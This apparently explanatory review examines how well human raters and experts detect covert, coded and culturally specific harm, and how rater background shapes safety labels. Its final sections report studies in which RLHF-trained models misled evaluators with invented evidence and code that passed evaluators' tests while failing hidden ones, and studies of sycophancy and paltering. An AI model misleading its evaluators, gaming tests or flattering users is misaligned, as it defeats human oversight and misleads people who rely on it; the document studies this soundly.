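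Workers tended to place the microaggressions around the middle of the scale. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong, even though they had no training and weren't asked about prejudice. Women and non-binary workers took more offence than men on average, but some remarks offended men more. It's encouraging that workers reacted at all, but they were asked only about offence, which drew their attention to it.

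In *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing* (2021), Nario, Lees and colleagues at Google and its Jigsaw unit asked crowdworkers directly about covert harm. They chose about 50,000 comments from news sites that mentioned an identity group and that some earlier raters, but no more than 40%, had called toxic.

With the researchers' early instructions, 43% of raters gave the wrong answer on a test question containing the openly insulting comment "Peter is an idiot". Some may have noticed the insult but put it in the wrong category. The researchers then added two questions that asked raters to think of openly toxic words, and of communities that a comment might insult implicitly. The error rate on that test question fell to 5%. Raters still often missed stereotypes and veiled threats, so the researchers added a table of examples, which they say improved accuracy again.

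With the final instructions, raters called the comments covertly offensive in 38% of their judgements and overtly offensive in another 11%, though most earlier raters had labelled the same comments non-toxic. The new raters may have understood more of the hidden meanings, or they may simply have become more willing to call a comment offensive after reading instructions that described many ways a comment can be offensive. The researchers had no independent reference labels for the full set, so they could not distinguish between these explanations from the totals.

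### Lay people who agreed with ChatGPT

In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT whether each of 795 implicitly hateful tweets from ElSherief and colleagues' dataset was hateful. ChatGPT called 636 of them hateful and 146 not hateful, and was uncertain about 13. Three experienced Mechanical Turk workers then judged each of the 159 tweets that ChatGPT had not called hateful.

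A rating of "hateful" counted as +1, "not hateful" as −1 and "not sure" as 0. Workers who saw only the tweet averaged −0.41, so they tended to agree with ChatGPT rather than the reference label. The average was −0.52 when workers also saw ChatGPT's explanation, and +0.29 when they instead saw a human annotator's summary of what the tweet implied.

One of the tweets asks whether "identitarianism" has a better future than the "alt right" label and mentions Identity Evropa, a white supremacist group. The human annotator summarized it as "non-white people are enemies". A worker who has never heard of Identity Evropa would miss the reference, see a dull question about political branding, and answer "not hateful". Someone who recognizes the group may give the same answer because they think the summary goes well beyond what the tweet says.

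The change to +0.29 doesn't show which kind of worker was more common. The summary may have given workers knowledge they lacked or indicated which answer to give, and it probably did some of both.

Huang and colleagues' result doesn't show what share of all implicit hate lay people miss, because the workers judged only tweets that ChatGPT had failed to flag, not the other 636. The researchers themselves found the unflagged tweets debatable or extremely subtle. The study also doesn't cleanly separate lay people from experts. About two thirds of the tweets in the source dataset were included because a majority of crowdworkers had called them implicitly hateful and a trained assistant had agreed. The disagreement was therefore partly between the study's crowdworkers and earlier crowdworkers who had read a definition and passed a quiz.

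### Some experts flag less and some flag more

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared crowdworkers with feminist and anti-racist activists who labelled tweets. The crowdworkers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech, which is the opposite of what we would expect if crowds simply missed harm that experts could see. The research assistants who rejected 15% of the crowd's implicit hate labels also flagged less than the crowd, although they checked only what the crowd had flagged.

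Waseem's result mainly shows how readily each group applies the label "hate speech", because flagging rates alone don't show how many of the extra tweets crowdworkers flagged were hateful. Crowdworkers may use the term for anything unpleasant, while activists may reserve it for fewer cases because they have thought harder about what it means. A crowd could therefore flag more tweets overall and still miss a dog whistle that every activist would catch.

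Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, found that experts flagged much more than students did. They studied 1,851 tweets with pictures from young people in Chicago, many of whom had links to gangs. A local violence prevention organisation helped them hire two African American experts who knew the area, its slang and its gangs. Two social work students labelled the same tweets. Unlike typical crowdworkers, the students received a briefing on local history and gang rivalries, spent a week reading the feeds of twenty users, and got feedback on 100 practice tweets.

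The students labelled 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets as aggressive, while the community experts labelled 13.4% and 20.3%. In about 95% of the disagreements over aggression, the experts saw it and the students did not. The groups agreed closely on posts about loss and drug use.

Patton and colleagues suggest that the two groups had different reasons for caution. For the experts, missing a threat could mean the death of someone they knew, while the students may have been anxious not to stereotype young Black people. Both explanations concern the criterion, or how readily each group calls a tweet aggressive, and the published rates offer some support for them. Students flagged roughly 24% of the tweets that at least one expert had called aggressive, and only about 1% of the rest. If the experts' labels are correct, the students had a respectable d′ of about 1.5 and a very strict criterion (c) of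 about 1.5.

But a stricter threshold doesn't explain how the students judged hand gestures. The experts distinguished "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows loyalty to the gang, from "throwing down" the sign, which insults it. Students and experts disagreed much more often when the picture included a gesture, yet a gesture did not make either student significantly more likely to see aggression. The students had apparently not learned to treat gestures as evidence, and telling them to flag more readily would not have taught them what the gestures meant.

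In interviews, the experts also explained that a handmade card in one picture came from prison, and that a drawing showed local rappers who had been killed. Patton and colleagues point out that hiring more non-experts would probably not have revealed the meaning of the gestures. A majority vote corrects errors caused by individual carelessness, but not those caused by ignorance that everyone in the pool shares.

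In the same study, the experts knew the community better than the students did, but this did not always make them more likely to see a problem. When a picture contained a joint and the groups disagreed about whether the tweet concerned substance use, the students said yes and the experts said no in about 95% of cases. The experts also admitted in interviews that they had sometimes selected the wrong label by accident.

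Other comparisons find a smaller gap between crowdworkers and experts. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), crowdworkers agreed with experts more than ChatGPT did when labelling comments that target a person or group. ChatGPT flagged too many comments by the experts' standard. Knowledge of a particular community probably matters more for interpreting a gang sign than for recognising an ordinary insult in an online argument.

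### Experts and lay raters on conversations

Research on conversations is closer to the work of a preference rater, but few studies compare experts with lay people, and even fewer do so on hostile content. The most relevant is *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), in which experts on empathic communication and crowdworkers assessed replies to people who had described their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged the reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding.

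A dismissive reply can look kind, so this is a plausible case of covert harm, though not of hostility. The 48% figure counts a conversation if even one crowdworker took the generous view, so the others may have agreed with the experts. In 50% of a second set of conversations, crowdworkers found strong signs that the replier had understood the person's experiences, while experts found them in 20%. The crowdworkers seem to have been more generous overall, which again suggests a difference in criterion. The researchers also think the crowdworkers paid too little attention to the context of the conversation, which would reduce their sensitivity.

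In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), students and experts rated the harmfulness of text from small language models. The study's main finding was that AI judges' ratings matched one another but not those of either human group. This is a reason not to use an AI judge's verdict as the reference label when testing people, but the study doesn't measure how much harm students miss.

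Experts do not always agree about chatbot safety. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians assessed how chatbots responded to adolescents in conversations about mental health, recording their judgements before they saw an automated score. After sessions meant to align their standards, they concluded that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective, and they struggled to agree on how cautious a chatbot should be. So a crowdworker who disagrees with one clinician has not necessarily missed anything.

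### Scoring raters against experts

Nearly every figure so far depends on someone's decision about which items are harmful. When experts make that decision, a hit means agreeing with them. The experts then have perfect sensitivity by definition, and a crowdworker who notices harm they missed is marked as raising a false alarm. Such a study can show that crowdworkers and experts differ, but it can't show that experts are better at spotting harm, because its scoring already assumes the experts are right.

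Patton and colleagues say they deliberately gave the community experts no definition of aggression because they wanted to learn it from them. This makes sense if the aim is to understand how a community reads its own posts. But it leaves no independent standard for judging whether 20% or 13% of the tweets were aggressive, and the experts themselves differed by that much.

Reference labels also depend on the labellers' own threshold for calling something harmful. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two doctoral researchers in computer science labelled responses from language models. When a response was ambiguous, they discussed it and labelled it non-harmful. This convention is reasonable, but it means that another rater who flags an ambiguous response is counted as raising a false alarm, whereas the opposite convention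 would count the same judgment as a hit.

A glossary has similar gaps. Kruk and colleagues used a language model to build a much larger collection of dog whistles, then checked 400 of its examples by hand. They found 85.3% correct by the glossary's definitions and 89.4% correct when they also accepted newer meanings. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a code for the idea that Muslims in general are a threat, but some Reddit users used it as a coded insult for liberals who support gay and transgender rights. A worker scored against the glossary could have been marked down for recognising the newer meaning.

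One response is to let members of the targeted group set the reference label. *ModelCitizens* (2025) uses "missed harm" for harm that members identify but outsiders miss, and "amplified harm" for content that outsiders object to but members consider benign. Using either term means assuming that members are right, which is often sensible but requires the group to have a settled view. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which concerns slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that members of the same community disagree and that comparing insiders with outsiders hides this.

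The circularity is less serious when a study tests knowledge that someone can check separately. Albertson rang churches to confirm that they knew the hymn, and Patton and colleagues asked their experts to explain what they had seen in the pictures. Kruk and colleagues asked workers to name the coded expression and its meaning, which is harder to guess than a yes or no. The workers' low scores on those questions are good evidence of poor sensitivity to dog whistles, if the glossary's meanings are right.

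Implied stereotypes are harder to test in this way. A researcher can use a glossary to check whether raters know what "soy" means, but no glossary explains the difference between asking Jamal about punctuality and asking Connor about his ambitions. The researcher can ask raters what each question implies and see whether they mention the stereotype, but someone then has to decide whether each explanation is correct, and informed people will disagree on many items.

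## Do a rater's background and beliefs change what the rater notices?

Raters' judgments of harm sometimes differ by race, gender, age or politics. In one conversation from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot answers, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of 104 American raters, 61 called the answer unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest weren't sure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% among White raters.

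Only 23 of the raters were Black and 25 White, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers also chose this conversation as an illustration. But a gap as large as the observed one would matter, because most projects collect only three to five ratings per item. If the observed percentages hold and the majority decides, a panel of three White raters would call the answer unsafe about 30% of the time, compared with about 78% for a panel of three Black raters.

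### A hundred opinions on each conversation

The lynching conversation comes from DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took 350 conversations, each up to five turns long, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They asked 123 raters in the United States to judge the chatbot's last reply in every conversation.

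Raters answered 16 questions about each reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy, and policy breaches such as endorsing a brand. A "yes" to any question counted as an "unsafe" verdict. The researchers removed 19 raters as unreliable, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 gave 36,400 verdicts, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

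In-house safety experts, who also write the guidelines for raters, labelled the same conversations. One expert chose each label and a panel of five checked it. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%.

The researchers aimed for a sample in which about half the conversations were unsafe. If the experts did label half of them unsafe, the crowd's majority vote caught about 40% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.15 and a c of about 0.83, so the majority leaned toward calling conversations safe. These figures describe the majority vote, and a reply can be labeled "safe" even when 40% of the raters objected to it.

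The experts' labels also follow company policy, so some of the crowd's "misses" may be replies that raters understood and didn't mind. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need further work to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

The DICES raters did a job fairly close to a preference rater's, since they judged a chatbot's replies for pay. But their form listed 16 things to look for, and preference raters usually have no such list.

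### Combinations of traits

Comparing two groups' average flagging rates can mislead, because some people flag a lot whatever their background and some conversations are worse than others. Homan and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian multilevel model, which accounts for each rater's tendency to flag and how bad each conversation is when estimating how much group membership adds. Because the model is Bayesian, each estimate comes with a range of plausible values, which is useful when a group is small.

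They applied the model to 252 raters in the United States and India and 1,340 conversations, including the 350 described above. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. East Asian women flagged conversations as unsafe roughly half as readily as White men. South Asian women flagged them more readily than White raters, though the result was also consistent with no added effect from the combination of race and gender. Younger raters generally flagged more than older ones, but 67% of the oldest group called the lynching conversation unsafe, compared with 55% of the youngest.

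Indigenous raters responded most strongly to how bad a conversation was. Their estimated chance of flagging rose from 20% for conversations that experts graded benign to 53% for those graded extreme, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 points. They seem to have been more sensitive to harm, at least by the experts' standard, because raters who were merely quicker to flag would have flagged more of the benign conversations too. However, the study had only ten Indigenous raters. It estimated that Indigenous raters without a college education were about three times as likely as White raters to flag, but the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 15.7 times, which is too wide to be informative.

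Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. They divided agreement within the group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, by a similar measure of agreement between members and outsiders. A ratio above 1 means the group has something like a shared view. To check that a ratio wasn't due to chance, they shuffled the demographic details among the raters many times and counted how often these random groups produced a ratio as extreme.

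For the 350 conversations, neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference. Latine raters were the only racial group that stood out, with a ratio of 1.14. Combinations of race and gender again showed more.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
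| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Only the ratio for White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests. White men agreed with one another largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". They may have missed the same harms or noticed and tolerated them, and the ratio can't distinguish between the two. Asian women agreed less with one another than with everyone else, so knowing that a rater is an Asian woman does little to help predict how she will judge a particular reply.

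All the agreement figures in the table are low. Even White men, the group with the clearest shared view, disagreed among themselves about many conversations.

### Beliefs and ratings of text about race

Demographic traits partly indicate what people believe, but researchers can also ask about beliefs directly. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Mechanical Turk workers rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts had an anti-Black meaning but no slurs or swearing, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Five were ordinary remarks in African American English, dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone. The workers then completed questionnaires about their attitudes.

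Racist beliefs best predicted how workers rated the anti-Black posts. The questionnaire measured these beliefs as resentment of minorities or denial that racial inequality exists. Workers who scored higher on them rated the posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and less offensive (−0.51). Workers who thought hate speech was harmful rated the posts more racist (0.53). Conservative workers rated them less racist (−0.44), as did workers who thought offensive speech should not be restricted (−0.47).

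The worker's own race mattered much less. On average, Black workers rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5, and White workers rated it 3.59. The two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly.

A correlation of −0.57 means that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation between workers in how racist they found these posts. That is a lot for a questionnaire, but part of it is close to circular, because one post's claim that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal" is roughly the belief the questionnaire measures. A worker who agrees with that post has understood it but doesn't think it's racist.

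Results for harmless posts in African American English were weaker. Workers with more racist beliefs rated these posts slightly more racist (0.09), but no attitude predicted how offensive workers found them. Black and White workers did not differ. In a second study, 173 workers rated 571 posts from existing datasets, six workers per post. Workers with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Conservative workers rated the posts in African American English more offensive and more racist. Unfamiliarity with the dialect may explain some of these false alarms, and better instructions might prevent them.

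Workers with more racist beliefs tended to give lower ratings to the anti-Black posts and, to a small extent, higher ratings to harmless posts in a Black dialect. If they were just reluctant to flag anything, they would have given lower ratings to both kinds of post. So a worker's beliefs seem to affect which texts look bad, as well as how bad a text has to look before the worker objects.

Sap and colleagues also compared the workers' ratings with scores from Perspective API, the toxicity detector that mostly missed the harm in Dammu and colleagues' conversations. For anti-Black posts, the detector's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with racism ratings from workers high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with ratings from the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it only hints that an automated system's scores can match one group's opinions more closely than another's.

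### Pictures, and raters in other countries

For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 AI-generated pictures. Agreement was low, at 0.24, partly because the researchers had favoured pictures that raters trained in safety policy had already disagreed about.

The groups differed, but only slightly. A randomly chosen woman gives a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For a Black and a White rater the figure is 57%, and for the youngest and oldest raters it is 50.3%. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), an earlier study of generated images, found that groups also differed in how closely they matched the experts' labels.

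Rastogi and colleagues asked each rater how harmful they found a picture and how harmful they thought others would find it. The gap between women and men shrank from 55% on the first question to 52% on the second, and the gap between Black and White raters shrank from 57% to 53%. Raters also tended to give higher scores when answering for others. This suggests that some raters who weren't bothered by a picture knew that others would be, although people may also give safer, more similar answers when they have to guess.

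Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed ratings of social media comments by more than 4,000 people in 21 countries. Raters from most regions agreed with one another more than with outsiders. The ratio of agreement within the region to agreement with outsiders was 1.36 in sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 in North America and 1.22 in western Europe, but close to 1 in the regions centred on India and China. Raters' age mattered for these comments, although it hadn't for the chatbot conversations, so a pool diverse enough for one task may not be diverse enough for another.

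### How well does background predict one person's ratings?

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found eight safety datasets, out of 1,062 candidates, that recorded both where raters came from and their demographic traits. They used a worldwide survey of values to group the raters' countries into cultural zones, then measured how much of the difference between individual raters the zones and the demographic traits each explained.

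Age, gender and ethnicity (where the dataset recorded it) explained on average about 5% of the variation between raters in how readily they flagged answers. Cultural zone, tested separately, also explained about 5%. Both effects were statistically significant in most of the datasets, and cultural zone still explained some of the variation after the researchers accounted for demographics. A developer who knows only a rater's age, gender and ethnicity therefore knows very little about how readily that person will flag an answer.

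Other studies support this. In Homan and colleagues' model, accounting for race, gender, age and education barely reduced the differences between individual raters. In *PluriHarms* (2026), which covers judgements of potentially harmful prompts, demographic traits, psychological traits and prompt features together explained about 31% of the variation in ratings. Differences in how strongly particular kinds of people reacted to particular topics explained very little. Saakyan and colleagues note that earlier work found raters' moral values and rating behaviour more predictive than demographics, but these are expensive to collect.

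A small average effect can hide large gaps on a few items. Most texts are about as harmful to one group as to another, but some, such as a reference to lynching, are not. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that a pool without enough cultural variety would probably label roughly 10% of the items they examined "safe", even though people from some cultural background would find them unsafe. This estimate depends on treating the objecting group as right, which is a decision about standards. Researchers who search hundreds of items for large gaps will find some by chance, particularly with about twenty raters in each group.

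### Raters who don't know what they are looking at

Groups may differ because some raters lack the knowledge to see the harm. In *Learning History, Facing Reality* (American Educator, 2021), the psychologist Phia Salter gives an example from her teaching. She shows students a 2008 Vogue cover with the basketball player LeBron James and the model Gisele Bündchen, and many think complaints that it is racist are wildly exaggerated. The complaints seem more reasonable to them after she shows them a 1917 army recruitment poster in which a gorilla carries off a White woman in much the same pose.

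The "Marley hypothesis" extends this idea to perceptions of racism in general. The hypothesis is that White Americans see less racism today than Black Americans do partly because they know less about past racism. It is named after Bob Marley, whose song "Buffalo Soldier" has a line about knowing your history.

In *The Marley Hypothesis*, Nelson, Adams and Salter tested whether knowledge of past racism helps explain how much racism people perceive today. They gave 199 White and 74 Black students a true-or-false quiz that mixed documented racist incidents with plausible invented ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of "Post-Racial" Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance*. The Black students recognised more of the real incidents but did not accept more of the invented ones, so they knew more and weren't just readier to believe that something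 racist had happened. In both groups, students who knew more history also perceived more racism in the present. The difference in knowledge between the groups statistically accounted for part of the difference in how much racism they perceived.

The White students all attended one Midwestern university and the Black students attended two historically Black ones, so the schools may have caused some of the gap. *Ignoring history, denying racism* (Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern among students at a single, racially diverse university. But *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (Strickhouser and colleagues, 2018) found no significant gap in knowledge in two replications in another region, so knowledge could not explain why the groups there perceived racism differently.

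In a related study with 463 participants, *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022), White Republicans knew less about past racism than White Democrats. This partly accounted for why they saw less racism in individual incidents, such as a server attending to all the White customers first and the only person of colour last. Zell, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism* that it remains unclear whether knowledge causes the difference, because the researchers only measured knowledge.

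Experiments that teach people history have had mixed effects on how much racism they perceive. Bonam and colleagues played White participants a radio interview about discriminatory housing policy, and they acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group. According to Salter, the interview had less effect on those who identified more strongly as White. *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression* (Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam, 2025) reports an experiment that taught people about racism in voting policy. The lesson worked best on people for whom racial identity mattered little, and highly identified White participants perceived less racism after it.

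None of these participants were raters. As with the Google experiment on covert toxicity, the results don't show whether people got better at recognising racism or just became more willing to call any incident racist. To tell, researchers would have to include incidents in which race certainly played no part and see whether people started calling those racist too.

### Raters who know and disagree

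Raters may also see the same thing and value it differently. Valentino and colleagues' participants often recognised racial hostility in a political message but weren't disturbed by it. Most American adults know what lynching was, so knowledge probably isn't the main issue with the lynching conversation either. A rater might have called the reply safe because it contained nothing hateful, or because the chatbot obviously hadn't understood the user. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence have made Black raters more sensitive to the subject. If so, the reply would matter more to them even if every rater understood the reference.

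The DICES data can't show which explanation is right, but a fairly simple study could. Researchers could ask raters what a reply refers to and who might object to it, and only then ask whether the reply is harmful. A rater who can't explain the reference lacks knowledge, while one who explains it correctly and still calls the reply safe has a different standard. DICES raters were asked whether each conversation was on a familiar topic, so researchers could first check whether the gaps shrink among those who said yes.

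Researchers could also test this by giving raters the missing background in notes, much as Huang and colleagues did with their summaries of tweets, and having them judge again. To check that the notes don't simply suggest an answer, researchers would have to attach equally confident notes to innocent texts. If raters then flag more of the coded texts and no more of the innocent ones, they have learned something from the background. If they flag more of both, the notes have only lowered their threshold for flagging. If nothing changes, they probably knew the background already or don't trust the notes.

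The two explanations call for different remedies. When raters miss harm out of ignorance, they lack a fact, such as what "soy" means as an insult. A developer can explain the meaning in a note, let raters look it up, or send the item to people who already know it.

If raters understand an answer but still disagree about it, more information won't produce agreement, and the developer has to decide whose standards count. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries, makes that decision openly. Its annotators judge whether a reply encourages or enables harm or illegal acts within the legal and social context of one country, so the same reply can be safe in one country and unsafe in another. Developers who take a majority vote also choose a standard, perhaps unintentionally, because the result depends on which people they hired.

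## Do raters notice harm in answers that please or convince them?

A rater can know the relevant facts, have sensible standards and still approve a harmful answer because it is persuasive or pleasant to hear. Some raters would choose the advice to skip the blood pressure tablets because it was so sympathetic. A persuasive mistake or a welcome compliment can raise an answer's score, unlike coded language that raters don't recognise.

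### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge answers from language models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, evaluators saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests.

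The evaluators were paid to grade model outputs, much as preference raters are, but they judged whether an answer was correct, not which of two they preferred. They were probably better qualified than most crowdworkers. The 35 people who did the reading task came from the freelancing site Upwork, and most said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. The ten who judged programs were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Correct judgements paid more, for instance $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task.

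Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot had shown that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the team imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

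| Task | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after | Mistaken judgements, before | Mistaken judgements, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper's summary reports that approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1% and 18.3%. These are percentage-point increases, from the first and third rows. In both cases, evaluators approved wrong answers about 60% more often after RLHF. The comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it could answer don't distort the result.

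The models hardly improved at either task, yet evaluators approved more of their work. For programs, overall approval rose by 14.3 points and mistaken judgements rose by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals went to programs that didn't work. Evaluators had become worse at telling working programs from broken ones, since if they had merely become readier to approve, they would have approved more of the working programs too. In the first reading experiment, mistakes rose by much more than approvals, so evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers than before, and their accuracy ended up below chance.

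Carelessness or bad luck is unlikely to explain why evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF. They didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and none of them saw the same question twice. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the increase doesn't come from a few gullible people. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Models trained with a reward for being correct also misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

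The evaluators' comments help explain what went wrong. Before RLHF, a bad argument was often easy to spot, for example because it started out in favour of answer A and ended in favour of B. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One answer about academic publishing contained made-up statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Programs written after RLHF were harder to read and tended to pass whatever tests the evaluators thought of. In one pair, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the original dataset. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and the evaluators easily caught its error.

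### Would ordinary training have this effect?

Wen and colleagues presented their result as something standard training produces by itself, but researchers who tried to build on their code came to doubt this. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. In the critics' check, GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all. A model trained this way cannot learn the right answers, but it can learn to argue well for whichever answer it picks. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

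The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment with whole stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They found milder problems in the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

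Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, because people who check a model's work can't read every long document either. That is a fair defence of giving the reward model too little information, but it is a weaker defence of hiding most of the story from the model that answers, which few developers would do on purpose. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people.

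The study is much better evidence about the human evaluators. The critics did not repeat the human study, and nothing they found in the code explains why evaluators who had the full passage believed an invented quotation. Even before RLHF, evaluators approved more than 40% of the wrong answers to reading questions and about 30% of the wrong programs. A wrong answer about a story is harmless, but a hurried rater could approve misleading medical or financial advice in the same way.

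*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found higher ratings and more misleading language after RLHF. More than 80% of answers received the top rating of 5 after training, well above the earlier share. On Marketplace, one of the study's benchmarks, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). This supports the worry that high ratings can reward misleading answers, but it doesn't show that a person read the misleading parts and failed to notice them.

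### When the person being pleased is the judge

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Suppose the woman asking about her father's tablets adds that she has already told him to skip a few, and the model praises her for knowing him so well. Enjoying the praise makes it harder for her to notice what is wrong with it. A hired rater who reads the exchange later has no personal stake in the praise, unless the rater wrote the question or has to imagine being the person who did.

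Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed convincingly. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

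Because nobody was flattering these crowdworkers, their mistakes are more like those of Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one. The test was also unusually hard, because the researchers had instructed a model to agree with the misconceptions and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 responses for each one. Raters would rarely see such carefully optimised responses in ordinary work.

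For evidence from real preference data, Sharma and colleagues turned to HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature counted:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

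Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a feature's weight, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. The formula predicted the crowdworkers' choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

An answer's agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether crowdworkers preferred it. But no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, and crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers. A model that learned from these choices would have mild incentives both to agree with people and to tell them the truth.

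Agreeing with a user is often right, as when the user says that Paris is the capital of France. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. Its judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of human labels in 92% of 299 test cases.

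The table gives the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users voting on answers to their own prompts | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
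| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in HH-RLHF it is much stronger when the user has the facts right than when the user is wrong about a moral question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reasonably conclude that this weakens the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. The Chatbot Arena results fit that conclusion less well. Voters there strongly preferred answers that agreed with their moral and interpersonal claims when the grader judged those claims invalid. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8% when the stakes for the user were low to 16.3% when they were high, while among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%.

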